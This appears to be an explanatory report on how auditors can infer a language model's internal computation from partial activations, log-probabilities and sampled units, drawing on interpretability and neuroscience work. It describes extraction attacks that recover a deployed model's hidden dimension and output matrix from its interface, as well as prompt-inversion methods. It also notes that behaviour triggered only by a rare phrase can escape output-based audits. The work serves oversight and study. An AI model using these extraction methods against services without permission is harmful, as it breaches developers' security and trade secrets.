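# What Partial Access to an AI Model's Activations Reveals About Its Computation

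## Activations, partial access, and the three questions an auditor can ask

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network. It turns text into lists of numbers, transforms those lists in a series of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Activations are the numbers the network computes along the way, and they change with the input. The model's weights are numbers fixed by training, and they determine how each layer transforms the numbers it receives.

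An auditor who wants to know whether a model is lying, or how it reaches an answer, would like to see all of its activations. Outside auditors usually see only some of them, or only the model's text output. How much they can conclude depends on which activations are missing and on what they want to know, since some conclusions require far fewer activations than others. Neuroscientists have had this problem for decades, because their instruments record from only a small share of a brain's cells, and they developed much of the theory of what can be concluded from a sample.

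### From tokens to logits

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a number. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. The model then replaces each number with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand values learned in training. From then on, each token position has its own running vector, called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to.

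A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions: the vector for "bat" may start out with features of both sport and animals, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier in the text. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately, a division of labour that *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out compactly. If h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, then, leaving aside a rescaling step,

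h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, uses this form. Since both parts only add to the vector, the vector at any layer equals the starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into logits, which are raw scores for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. The model's hidden dimension is the length of the vector that this final matrix multiplies.

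A unit is one coordinate of any of these vectors, and many papers call it a neuron. Inside the MLP, the model applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, so a single unit can have its own meaning. The residual stream has no such operation, so one could rotate the whole vector, adjust the weights to match, and get the same computation. A concept there is therefore more likely to correspond to a direction, which is a weighted mixture of many units. A random sample of residual-stream units tends to contain some information about every concept, while a random sample of MLP units contains the full activations of some neurons and omits the others.

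Fix one layer and one token position, run the model on a set of prompts, and write down the vector each time. The result is a table with inputs as rows and units as columns (the values here are made up):

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | … | Unit 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What month is six months after August? | 0.31 | −1.20 | 0.04 | … | 0.77 |
| What month is two months after April? | 0.28 | −0.95 | 0.41 | … | −0.12 |
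| 6+8= | −0.07 | −1.18 | 0.09 | … | 0.35 |

Each combination of layer and token position has its own table like this one. Coverage is the share of these activations that the auditor observes, across units, layers, positions and relevant inputs.

### Three questions about the same table

An auditor can ask what information the table contains. Answering this is called decoding, and the usual tool is a probe, a small classifier, most often linear, that learns from labelled examples to predict a property from a row of activations. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the row, W and b are learned, and g converts the result into a prediction. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, those activations contain information about the property, but Barez and colleagues stress that later layers may not use it.

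The question of geometry is what shape the rows form as points in space. They may lie near a line or a circle, or spread out in many independent directions. An auditor can study this without labels, although labels help in recognising the shape.

The hardest of the three questions is about mechanism, the causal steps by which the network gets from input to output. The standard way to test a proposed step is an intervention, which means changing an activation, running the rest of the computation from there, and observing the effect on the output.

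*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, answers "what month is six months after August?". The month is easy to recover from the activations at its own token, where the twelve months lie on a circle. An auditor with these recordings can answer the first two questions, but not the third, which is how the model computes the answer. The model could move six steps round the circle, from August to February, or it could add 6 and 8, get 14, and convert 14 into February. Both methods give the same answer, and both are compatible with a circle at the month's token.

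Feucht and colleagues settled the question with activation patching, which copies part of an activation from one run of the model into another. They first searched for a small set of directions (eight, for months) that carried the relevant quantity, then copied only the component along those directions. When they copied it at layer 18 from the prompt "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer February, about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they copied it from the August question into an unrelated sum, the model tended to output 14 or, oddly, 114. Across all the month questions, the expected sum appeared in more than 60% of cases, and a month never did. So the model adds in ordinary base 10 and converts the sum to a month afterwards. It can get the sum right even when it gets the month wrong. For questions it had answered incorrectly,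 such as twenty months after October, patching still produced the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of interventions.

Full access does not guarantee agreement about mechanisms either. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied plain addition in the same Llama model and two others. They concluded that the models place numbers on a helix and combine two helices much like turning the hand of a clock. According to a rival account they cite, the models rely on a collection of rules of thumb in particular neurons. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that small networks with similar structures, trained on the same clock-style addition, end up with different algorithms, so knowing the task, the answers and roughly the architecture is not enough to infer the method.

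### Four ways in which access falls short

An auditor may see only some of a model's units. In the calendar case, 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of that MLP, carry out the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers alike. An auditor with access to a random tenth of the MLP's neurons would see about three of those 28 on average.

An auditor may lack whole layers or token positions, which can mislead more than having only a thin sample of units. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, tested where Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer model, represents its partner's expertise during research-planning dialogues. A probe did best at layer 8, with an accuracy of 0.79 where guessing gives 0.25, and was close to guessing by layer 40. The causal effect, however, was much larger in later layers. Injecting the difference in activations between an expert and a novice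 partner at layer 8 shifted a late-layer readout by 0.01 of the full amount, compared with 0.86 for injection at layer 36. An auditor with only layer 8 would find information that has almost no effect at that depth, and one with only layer 40 might report that the model does not represent its partner's expertise. The readout was itself a probe at a depth where probes find little, so the effect on the model's next-token predictions is stronger evidence. Late injections changed about a third of the five most probable next tokens, and early ones changed hardly any. The study covers one model and 28 synthetic dialogues, and the exact layers will differ elsewhere.

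The inputs may be too few, or of the wrong kind. A model can work out that two months after April is June either by moving around a circle of months or by adding 4 and 2. Only questions that run past December distinguish the two procedures, so without them even an auditor who sees every unit can't tell which one the model uses.

Finally, the auditor may be able to record activations but not change them. Recordings can then mislead in two ways, because a probe can find information the model doesn't use and miss information it does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both problems in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing activations with those from another image changed the answer, although probes recovered little of the count. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from the activations for the image patches that show the objects,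 but replacing those activations no longer affected the answer.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

These gaps do not match the usual categories of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the probabilities of output tokens or some of the activations. White-box access covers all the internals, including the weights.

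Published definitions agree on what counts as the least and the most access, but differ on where activations belong. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) gives inner activations as an example of grey-box access but also lists activations under white-box access. It also describes "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model through an interface but cannot copy its parameters. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, make a more useful distinction. They class observing activations as grey-box access, and viewing and changing them in full as white-box access. They count the model's raw written reasoning as black-box access, while Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give it as an example of grey-box access.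 *Frontier AI Auditing* also lists activations and gradients under "model internals", separate from weights.

Incident investigators use "grey-box" differently. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has a deployed system's logs, prompts and tool-use records, but no access to model internals. A report that uses only the term "grey-box" may therefore be based on thousands of activations or none. It helps to state which layers, positions, units and inputs the access covered, and whether the auditor could change anything.

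### What carries over from brain recording

A neuroscientist's data form the same kind of table, with stimuli or moments in a task as rows and neurons as columns. In *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) asked what one can infer from this table when it covers "only an infinitesimal fraction" of the relevant cells. Experiments at the time typically recorded hundreds of neurons from circuits of a million to a billion. The number that instruments could record at once was doubling about every 7.4 years, and at that rate full coverage was more than a century away. In *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior*, Urai, Doiron and colleagues (2021) found that the trend had held and that the number recorded with optical methods was growing even faster. By then, researchers had recorded whole brains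 cell by cell only in small, transparent animals such as larval zebrafish, and doing the same in mice was estimated to be two decades to a century away.

Neuroscientists can record only some of the neurons in a circuit, and Gao and Ganguli pose this problem in a form that also fits an AI model. A circuit has N neurons, the experimenter records M of them over P stimuli, and the activity varies in K independent directions, plus noise. They ask which values of these quantities let the experimenter recover K, or identify the stimulus from a single trial. In their analysis, the answer depends heavily on K and the noise and hardly at all on N, which is encouraging for anyone who can observe only a small part of a large system.

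The comparison fails in three ways, the first of which is noise. A neuron responds a little differently each time an animal sees the same picture, so experimenters repeat trials and average the results. A model with fixed weights produces the same activations for the same tokens, apart from tiny rounding differences, so an auditor learns almost nothing by repeating a prompt and can run new ones instead.

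Another difference is that every AI model's weights provide its complete wiring diagram, while such diagrams exist for only a few small animals. The animal diagrams are valuable. For example, Urai and colleagues describe how the fruit fly's diagram let researchers turn recordings of direction-tracking cells into a model of the circuit. But researchers can have a complete diagram without understanding how the network works. Gao and Ganguli remarked in 2015 that researchers could run virtually any experiment on an artificial network and still lacked a meaningful account of how it worked, and Barez and colleagues still count incomplete explanations among the main limits of the field.

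Neuroscientists lack recordings from some neurons because their electrodes cannot reach them, whereas AI developers choose to withhold activations to protect trade secrets and security. An auditor can therefore ask for particular units or layers, but also has to ask who chose the ones on offer, because that choice can bias the sample unless it is random. Neuroscience had a milder form of this problem when experimenters recorded a few cells at a time and usually picked those that responded strongly to whatever they were studying.

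### A running example

For example, an auditor might study a layer with 4,096 units, the width that *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) gives for Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both text and images. The vector is the residual stream at the last token of each prompt. The auditor sees 400 randomly chosen units on 1,000 prompts and cannot change any of the layer's units. In Gao and Ganguli's notation, N is 4,096, M is 400, P is 1,000, and K is unknown.

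The full table for this layer and position has 4,096,000 entries, and the auditor holds 400,000 of them, a little under a tenth. If the model has 32 layers and each prompt is 50 tokens long, the residual stream across the whole model takes on about 6.6 billion values over the 1,000 prompts, and the auditor has only one in every 16,384. The first fraction is the relevant one for decoding a property that is plainly present at this layer and position. For working out the mechanism, the relevant fraction is closer to the second, because the auditor has not seen the layers and positions where the model computes these activations and later uses them.

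## What can be learned from output probabilities alone

An auditor with the least access sends a prompt and gets text back. Some interfaces have also returned log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. The model computes these from an activation vector with one matrix multiplication and a normalisation, so an auditor who has enough of them can recover most of what that vector contains.

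### Why logits expose the last layer

Let d be the hidden dimension and h the final hidden state, which is the vector that the model multiplies by a fixed matrix W to get the logits z:

z = Wh

W has one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary, and d columns. If V is 100,000 and d is 4,096, each logit vector has 100,000 entries but is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 columns. So all the logit vectors the model can produce lie in a 4,096-dimensional subspace.

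An auditor can see this from outside by running n prompts and making the logit vectors the columns of a matrix Q. Then Q = WH, where the columns of H are the n final hidden states. The rank of a matrix is its number of linearly independent columns, and the rank of a product cannot exceed that of either factor, so the rank of Q is at most 4,096 however many prompts the auditor runs. It equals 4,096 if W and H both have rank 4,096. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this argument to measure models from outside in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), and they consider it very unlikely that either matrix has a lower rank.

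With the 1,000 prompts of the running example, Q has 1,000 columns, so the auditor learns only that the hidden dimension is at least 1,000. With 5,000 prompts, the rank stops at 4,096, and the other 904 columns are redundant.

Singular value decomposition gives this count by writing Q as a sum of simple patterns, each weighted by a singular value. In exact arithmetic, 4,096 of the 5,000 singular values would be positive and 904 would be zero. Rounding errors turn the zeros into small positive numbers, so Carlini and colleagues located the cutoff by finding the largest ratio between one singular value and the next. This gave the hidden dimension to within one on five of six open models. For Pythia-1.4B, for example, it gave 2,047 instead of 2,048. For GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of the official 768, and they found that the model's final states effectively occupy only 757 dimensions.

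The same decomposition yields W up to an unknown d × d matrix G. The outputs can't determine G, because a model with the matrix WG and the hidden state G⁻¹h would produce the same logits. In the example, W has about 410 million entries and G about 17 million, so the outputs determine most of the layer's degrees of freedom.

### Log-probabilities as measurements of the final hidden state

Interfaces return log-probabilities, not logits. The log-probability of token i is its logit minus a normalising term, log Σ exp(z), which is the same for every token. The term cancels when one subtracts one log-probability from another:

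log pᵢ − log pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

Here wᵢ is row i of W. Each difference is therefore a linear measurement of the final hidden state along the fixed direction wᵢ − wⱼ.

Using one of 4,097 tokens as the reference for the rest gives 4,096 differences, which form a vector m = Ah, where the rows of A are the 4,096 directions. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) proves that such differences, for any fixed set of d tokens, are a linear transformation of the hidden state. If A is invertible, the transformation loses no information. Some tokens have nearly dependent rows in W, so in practice Nazir and colleagues used d + 100 randomly chosen tokens. Using an outside estimate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden dimension, they calculated that about 4,600 log-probabilities could replace the model's full set of 100,277.

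An auditor can therefore train a linear probe on the final hidden state without seeing any activations. A probe computes a score w · h + b. Since h = A⁻¹m, a different set of weights gives the same score when applied to m. The auditor doesn't need to know A or W, because training on labelled examples finds the new weights directly. However, the set of tokens must stay the same across prompts. And if A is close to singular, small rounding errors in the log-probabilities turn into large errors along some directions of h.

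Output probabilities reveal less about the geometry of activations than about what can be decoded from them. An unknown linear map preserves the number of independent directions but stretches some more than others, so a circle of months may appear as a long ellipse, and distances between inputs mean little. Carlini and colleagues show that the outputs in principle determine W up to a rotation or reflection, which would preserve distances, but their efficient algorithm recovers W only up to an arbitrary linear map.

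Nazir and colleagues also trained a second model to reconstruct hidden prompts from these vectors. It recovered 24% of unseen prompts word for word using the vector from a single generation step of Llama 2 Chat, and 51% using vectors from 64 steps. With 64 steps, it recovered about 60% of programming prompts, compared with 17% for the best earlier method. Results for Llama 3 were lower. The gain from extra steps fits their explanation that some parts of the prompt do not affect the output until later in the response. One final hidden state is therefore an incomplete record of the prompt, at least for a decoder of this kind.

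### What twenty log-probabilities leave undetermined

Few interfaces have offered thousands of log-probabilities per prompt. *Class ResponseTextDoneEvent.Logprob*, a page of OpenAI's documentation for programmers, describes a field with the values for the 20 most likely tokens. Twenty log-probabilities give 19 independent differences. The number of direct linear measurements of a 4,096-dimensional state depends on the interface as follows:

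| Returned for each prompt | Linear measurements of the final hidden state |
|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of all 100,000 tokens | 4,096, the complete state up to a linear map |
| Log-probabilities of the same 4,097 tokens each time | 4,096, if the directions are independent |
| Log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens | 19, along directions that change with the prompt |
| Log-probability of the one token produced | None |
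| Text only | None |

Nineteen measurements leave 4,077 directions in which the hidden state could change without affecting any of them. The measurements also differ between prompts, because the 20 most likely tokens after a question about months are not the 20 most likely after a line of code, so an auditor cannot simply stack them into a table and train a probe on it.

Besides the 19 numbers, the auditor learns only that no other token is more likely than the twentieth, and how much probability the remaining tokens share. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much uncertainty about the next-token distribution this leaves. It uses total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any set of tokens. With properly normalised log-probabilities and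 a large vocabulary, two distributions that both fit the data can differ by as much as the total probability of the unseen tokens. This maximum averaged 0.176 for a small Qwen3 model trained on mathematics when the auditor saw 20 tokens.

The 20 values covered about 82% of the probability in that model, which may be plenty to show what it is likely to write next. But they are less than half a percent of the measurements needed to recover a 4,096-dimensional hidden state.

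If an interface returned raw scores without the normalising term, the auditor would not know the size of the unseen share either. The possible difference in the Qwen3 model would then average 0.908, and would still average 0.809 with 100 tokens.

### What production interfaces revealed, and what they return now

In early 2024, an outsider could still apply the rank argument to commercial models. OpenAI's interface returned only a few log-probabilities at a time, but it also let users adjust the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues showed that these two features were enough to reconstruct full logit vectors. With OpenAI's permission, they tested five of its models. They found hidden dimensions of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for one or two dollars each. OpenAI confirmed these numbers and those for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but asked the researchers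 not to publish the GPT-3.5 Turbo numbers. The researchers also recovered the whole matrix W for ada and babbage, up to the unknown G, for 4 and 12 dollars respectively.

This was the first precise information anyone had extracted about the inside of a deployed transformer, but it covered only the last layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract earlier layers, because those layers are nonlinear.

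OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make such measurements harder or more expensive, but log-probabilities remained available for a time. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini on Google's cloud platform in July 2025, with scores for the chosen token and its main alternatives. J_Kvt later asked on Google's developer forum why newer models lacked them (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*) and was told that Gemini 3 models intentionally no longer return them.

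OpenAI also introduced its restrictions in steps. GPT-5.2 returned log-probabilities only when the user turned its reasoning off, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*. *Using GPT-6.2* lists them among the parameters that the current models do not support at all. Anthropic lets developers call Claude through OpenAI's software, but the log-probability field is "always empty", according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. Auditors now need an agreement with the developer to use the linear algebra above on these models.

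Outsiders can still estimate a model's size from an interface that returns very little. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) uses only the log-probability of each token the model produces and the time the first token takes to arrive. It estimates the hidden dimension with a noisier version of the rank argument. It estimates the depth (the number of layers) and the parameter count from the delay, because with long inputs the delay grows roughly in proportion to depth times hidden dimension.

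Across 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, the method's estimate of the hidden dimension was off by 23% on average. It was exactly right for 4 models and within 10% for 12, while the worst errors were between 49% and 64%. For models with at least three billion parameters, estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average, given an accurate hidden dimension. For smaller models, those errors often exceeded 100%. The method typically uses about 400 billion tokens per model, 12 to 190 times as many as the 2024 approach. With Llama-3.1-8B, even the largest number of tokens tested was too small for the singular values to show a clear drop near 4,096, the model's hidden dimension.

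An auditor can use such an estimate mainly to work out what share of a layer they have been given. If someone provides 400 units from a layer of undisclosed width, and the estimate is 4,096 with an error of 23% either way, the 400 units are between 8% and 13% of the layer. The method does not apply as it stands to a model like GPT-6.2, which returns no log-probabilities. Ellis and colleagues describe an alternative by Li (2026) that needs only text. It tests the model on obscure facts, which a model can recall only if it has stored them, and infers the parameter count by comparing the results with those of models of known size.

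### Low rank across whole sequences

The rank limit of d holds for a single next token because one matrix produces all its logits. The architecture does not impose the same limit on longer continuations, since the model runs all its nonlinear layers again for each further token. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) tested whether trained models have a similar low-rank structure anyway.

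They built a larger matrix with a row for each beginning of a text and a column for each pair of a possible continuation and a candidate next token. Each entry is the logit the model gives that token after reading the beginning and the continuation. If such a matrix had rank r, r numbers about the beginning would be enough to calculate the model's logits after every continuation, using only linear algebra.

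With up to 10,000 beginnings and as many continuations, the singular values fell off as a power law. The i-th was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α about 0.536 for the open model OLMo-7B and slightly above 1/2 for most others. The value 1/2 is a threshold because the squared error of the best rank-r approximation is the sum of the remaining squared singular values:

error² ∝ Σ i^(−2α), summed over i > r

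When α is above 1/2, this sum stays finite even for an infinitely large matrix, so for any given relative accuracy, some fixed rank is enough no matter how large the matrix is. When α is below 1/2, the rank needed keeps growing with the matrix. An untrained OLMo-1B had an α of about 0.374, and the low-rank structure appeared early in training, so the structure comes from training rather than from the architecture.

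"Low" rank is relative here. With an α of 0.536, the sum of the squared singular values only just converges. If the power law continued indefinitely, capturing half of that sum would take a rank of about 9,000, and capturing 90% would take a rank in the tens of trillions. A more practical measure is the error in the predicted next-token probabilities, which fell steadily as Golowich and colleagues raised the rank from 5 to 500. The curve was similar for larger and smaller matrices.

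They also found that they could approximate OLMo-1B's predictions after a given text with a fixed weighted sum of its logits after other texts, even when those other texts were shuffled nonsense. Over 15 tokens, the approximation was closer to the model than an earlier checkpoint from its training was. When they chose the weights using only the immediate next token, the approximation was good for that token but much worse afterwards, so the model's last matrix doesn't fully explain the structure. They still had to query the model on the target text to find the weights.

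A second paper by Golowich, Liu and Shetty, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), proves that an algorithm can learn any model with approximately low logit rank in polynomial time if it can request the full log-probabilities after any text it chooses. Text samples alone are not enough in general. Even a model of logit rank 2 can encode noisy parity, a pattern that depends, with occasional errors, on whether the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient algorithm can learn this pattern from samples.

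The theorem guarantees a second model whose distribution over whole texts is close to the original's in total variation, but it guarantees nothing about the original's weights or layers. A model whose logit rank is exactly low has the same output distribution as a much simpler network with no attention or MLPs, which keeps a single vector and multiplies it by a matrix for each new token. Even a perfect copy of the outputs would therefore not determine how the original model computes them.

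The guarantee also has a gap for rare inputs. The theorem measures closeness over the texts that the original model tends to produce. If a phrase turns up with a probability below the permitted error, the copy can respond to it in any way without violating the guarantee. The theorem therefore gives no assurance to an auditor looking for behaviour that only such a phrase triggers.

Current models do not clearly meet the theorem's condition either. The theorem requires the approximation error to fall as 1/r^C for some large constant C, where r is the rank. In OLMo2-1B, the measured error fell as about 1/r^0.1, so halving the error would require a rank roughly a thousand times larger. However, a simplified version of the algorithm, run on a model with eight million parameters, produced readable but odd children's stories.

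Experiments by Nie and colleagues also suggest that models with similar output probabilities can behave differently. They trained a student model on a teacher model's full log-probabilities for the text of mathematics problems. The student closed 99% of the measured gap in next-token predictions but gained only 56% of the teacher's advantage in solving problems. A student trained on the teacher's written solutions gained 96% of it.

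### Earlier layers and unexpressed computation

Even a complete set of log-probabilities gives the auditor only the final hidden state. That vector is the sum of what the layers have added, and the auditor cannot recover the individual contributions from it. In the calendar example, the final state has to favour "February", but the evidence for how the model reached that answer was the 14 at layer 18. Information can also become harder to read on the way to the final state, as the partner's expertise did in the dialogues that Okamoto and Sarti studied.

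*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) builds on a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that, under conditions GPT-2 meets, no two inputs give the same last-layer states across all token positions. Those states therefore determine the input, and the input and the weights together determine every activation in the model. This does not contradict the point above, because an auditor who wrote the prompt already knows the input but still lacks the weights, or recordings that show what the model did with it.

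A model may also compute things that its next-token distribution does not show. W normally has full rank, so every direction in the final hidden state changes some logit, though the change may be too small to survive rounding. Other information need not reach the final state at the position where it is computed. Later tokens can read it from the middle layers through attention, so it may influence the output only many tokens later, or only if the conversation goes a certain way. An auditor who sees only the outputs would have to find a prompt that makes this information affect them.

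*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) provides a small test of how much output probabilities add to what the inner layers already contain. Its probes used the activations of a selected layer to judge whether sentences were grammatical. Giving the probes the probability of the whole sentence too did not consistently improve their judgments on three test sets, and the activations predicted that probability moderately well. The layer already contained most of what the probability could contribute. The probability contains much less of what is in the activations, because it is a single number compatible with countless different activation vectors.

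The auditor in the running example has 400 units from a layer in the middle of the model. Full log-probabilities would also give the auditor the vector at the end of the model, but not the middle layer's 3,696 missing units, so any conclusion about that layer would still have to come from the sample.

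## Estimating dimensionality and similarity from a sample of units

An auditor who sees 400 of a layer's 4,096 units can estimate K, the number of independent directions in which the layer's activations vary, but the usual calculation underestimates K. The usual score for comparing two models also makes them look less alike than they are when it is computed from a sample of units. Both errors follow known formulas, so the auditor can predict them and remove most of them.

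### The participation ratio

The calculation starts from the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of units varies together across inputs. Its eigenvalues are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions, beginning with the direction in which the activations spread out most. One could count the eigenvalues above zero, but then a direction with a trace of variance would count as much as the largest. The participation ratio is a softer count:

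PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If 50 eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is 50. If the nonzero eigenvalues are unequal, the ratio is lower than their number. *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* (Wang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a population with eigenvalues 7, 7 and 1. Their sum is 15, its square is 225, and the squares of the eigenvalues add up to 99, so the participation ratio is 225/99, or about 2.27. Eigenvalues of 9, 3 and 3 give the same ratio, although the first cloud of points is shaped like a pancake and the second like a cigar.

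Large eigenvalues dominate the participation ratio. If one direction holds half of the variance, the ratio stays below 4, even if the other half is spread over thousands of directions. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) reports that in typical data with a participation ratio of N, the N directions with the most variance account for 70–80% of the total.

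### How sampling lowers the estimate

Chun and colleagues asked what happens when one computes the participation ratio from P inputs and Q units, drawn at random from a much larger table. They found that, on average,

1/(naive estimate) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/(true value)

In the running example, P is 1,000 and Q is 400. If the true value is 200, the right-hand side is 0.001 + 0.0025 + 0.005 = 0.0085, and the auditor's calculation gives about 118. The auditor can recover the true value by subtracting the first two terms from 1/118 and inverting the remainder, which gives about 200.

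The size of the error depends on the true value as well as on the sample:

| Inputs | Units | Estimate if the true value is 50 | If it is 200 | If it is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 32 | 63 | 83 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 43 | 118 | 222 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 44 | 132 | 278 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 45 | 138 | 308 |

With 400 units and 1,000 prompts, doubling the units helps more than running ten times as many prompts, because the smaller of the two numbers contributes more to the error. The table also shows that the naive estimate can't exceed about 286 with this sample, however many dimensions the layer has. The inversion becomes unreliable close to that ceiling. A 5% error in either direction on a naive estimate of 118 gives a corrected value between about 184 and 218. A naive estimate of 250 corresponds to a true value of 2,000, but the same 5% error gives a range of 1,400 to 3,200.

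The formula assumes that P, Q and the true value are all large, that all inputs produce about the same total activity, and that all units are about equally active. When activity is uneven, Chun and colleagues replace P and Q with effective numbers, multiplying each by the fraction of inputs or units that respond strongly. If that fraction were one half for the auditor's units, a true value of 200 would appear as about 91 instead of 118. The auditor could first rescale every unit to the same variance, but would then measure the dimensionality of the rescaled activations, which may differ from that of the original activations.

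### The corrected estimator

The reason for the bias also suggests a better remedy than inverting the formula. Write x(i, α) for the activation of unit α on input i. Leaving aside the step of subtracting each unit's mean, the participation ratio is one average divided by another:

PR = average of x(i, α)² x(j, β)² / average of x(i, α) x(j, α) x(i, β) x(j, β)

Both averages run over all pairs of inputs i and j and all pairs of units α and β. Each product in the denominator multiplies the four entries where two rows of the table cross two columns. These products largely cancel because some are positive and some are negative. But when α and β are the same unit, the product is x(i, α)² x(j, α)², which is never negative. The same happens when i and j are the same input. Under the formula's assumptions, the products with a repeated unit or input are on average about as large as those in the numerator.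 If the true value is 200, that makes them about 200 times the correct denominator.

In an infinitely large table, such coincidences would be too rare to matter. In the auditor's table, one combination in 400 uses the same unit twice and one in 1,000 uses the same input twice. These repeats raise the denominator by 200/400 + 200/1,000, or 70%, which lowers the result from 200 to 200/1.7, or about 118.

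Chun and colleagues therefore average only over combinations in which all the inputs differ and all the units differ. This makes the numerator and the denominator each correct on average, and it doesn't require units or inputs to be equally active. Their ratio still has a small, usually negligible bias. Subtracting the means adds terms with up to four different inputs, so the method needs at least four inputs. Its running time grows at the same rate as the naive calculation's.

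A first test used generated data with 50 true dimensions and some added noise. For 100 units and 200 inputs, the formula predicts a naive estimate of about 29, ignoring the noise. The corrected estimator gave about 50 over a wide range of sample sizes and was slightly off only with very few units or inputs.

Chun and colleagues ran a harder test on four brain datasets, all recorded while the subjects looked at natural images: mouse primary visual cortex, two areas of macaque visual cortex, and human brain scans. Nobody knows the true dimensionality of these datasets, so they took random subsets of each and checked whether the estimate changed with subset size. The naive estimate rose as they added units or images, while the corrected one hardly changed. Correcting only for the number of units left the estimate sensitive to the number of images, and vice versa. These results are averages over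 50 to 500 random subsets, though, and an auditor has just one sample. A stable estimate can also be wrong if the whole recording over-represents some kinds of cell.

Chun and colleagues tested the correction on Llama 3, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages and the activations of all 4,096 units at the last token of each sentence. Since every unit was present, only the correction for inputs mattered, and correcting for units alone did no better than the naive estimate. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language, the naive estimate can't exceed 48 in any layer. It was far too low but still showed dimensionality rising towards the middle of the model and then falling. The corrected estimate showed finer differences between layers. Because the test hid none of Llama's units, the case for using the correction when an auditor sees only a tenth of a layer rests on the theory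 and on the synthetic and brain data.

The standard estimator gives the dimensionality expected from an infinite population of similar units, but a separate version applies to a layer of known size. For a layer of 4,096 units, the approximate formula gives the reciprocal of 1/200 + 1/4,096, or about 191, which is less than 5% below the infinite-population value of 200. The difference is larger in a narrow layer with many dimensions. The finite version requires the total number of units, but an error in that number has little effect here. If the auditor had only an outside estimate of the width, with the 23% average error that Ellis and colleagues reported, the result would range from about 188 to 192.

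Neither version can correct for a biased choice of units by itself. If the auditor knows how likely the developer was to include each kind of unit, they can compensate using weights that Chun and colleagues provide. The weights can't correct for units that the developer would never have included. As a partial check, an auditor can compute the corrected estimate on random subsets of 100, 200 and 400 of the units. A steady drift means that something other than sampling error is affecting the estimate, but the 400 units may be unrepresentative even if the estimate stays level.

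The participation ratio counts straight directions, so it overstates the number of variables needed to describe a curved shape. Twelve months evenly spaced around a circle have a participation ratio of 2, although the angle alone locates each month. Chun and colleagues also apply their estimator to small neighbourhoods of points, where a curve is nearly straight. On noisy synthetic data, this recovered the true local dimensionality, while TwoNN, a popular method based on distances to the two nearest neighbours, greatly overestimated it.

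### Does brain dimensionality level off?

Neuroscientists disagree about whether the dimensionality of brain activity keeps growing as they record more neurons. Auditors can learn from this dispute because some of it comes from which estimator and which neurons the researchers chose.

In small samples, the estimated dimensionality should grow with the number of neurons, whatever the true value is. When Q is far below the true value, 1/Q dominates the formula, and the naive estimate is close to the number of neurons. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016) found in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity* that dimensionality in the sensory cortex of rats grew linearly with the number of neurons, and faster between trials than during responses to a stimulus. Linear growth does not show whether or where the estimate will level off.

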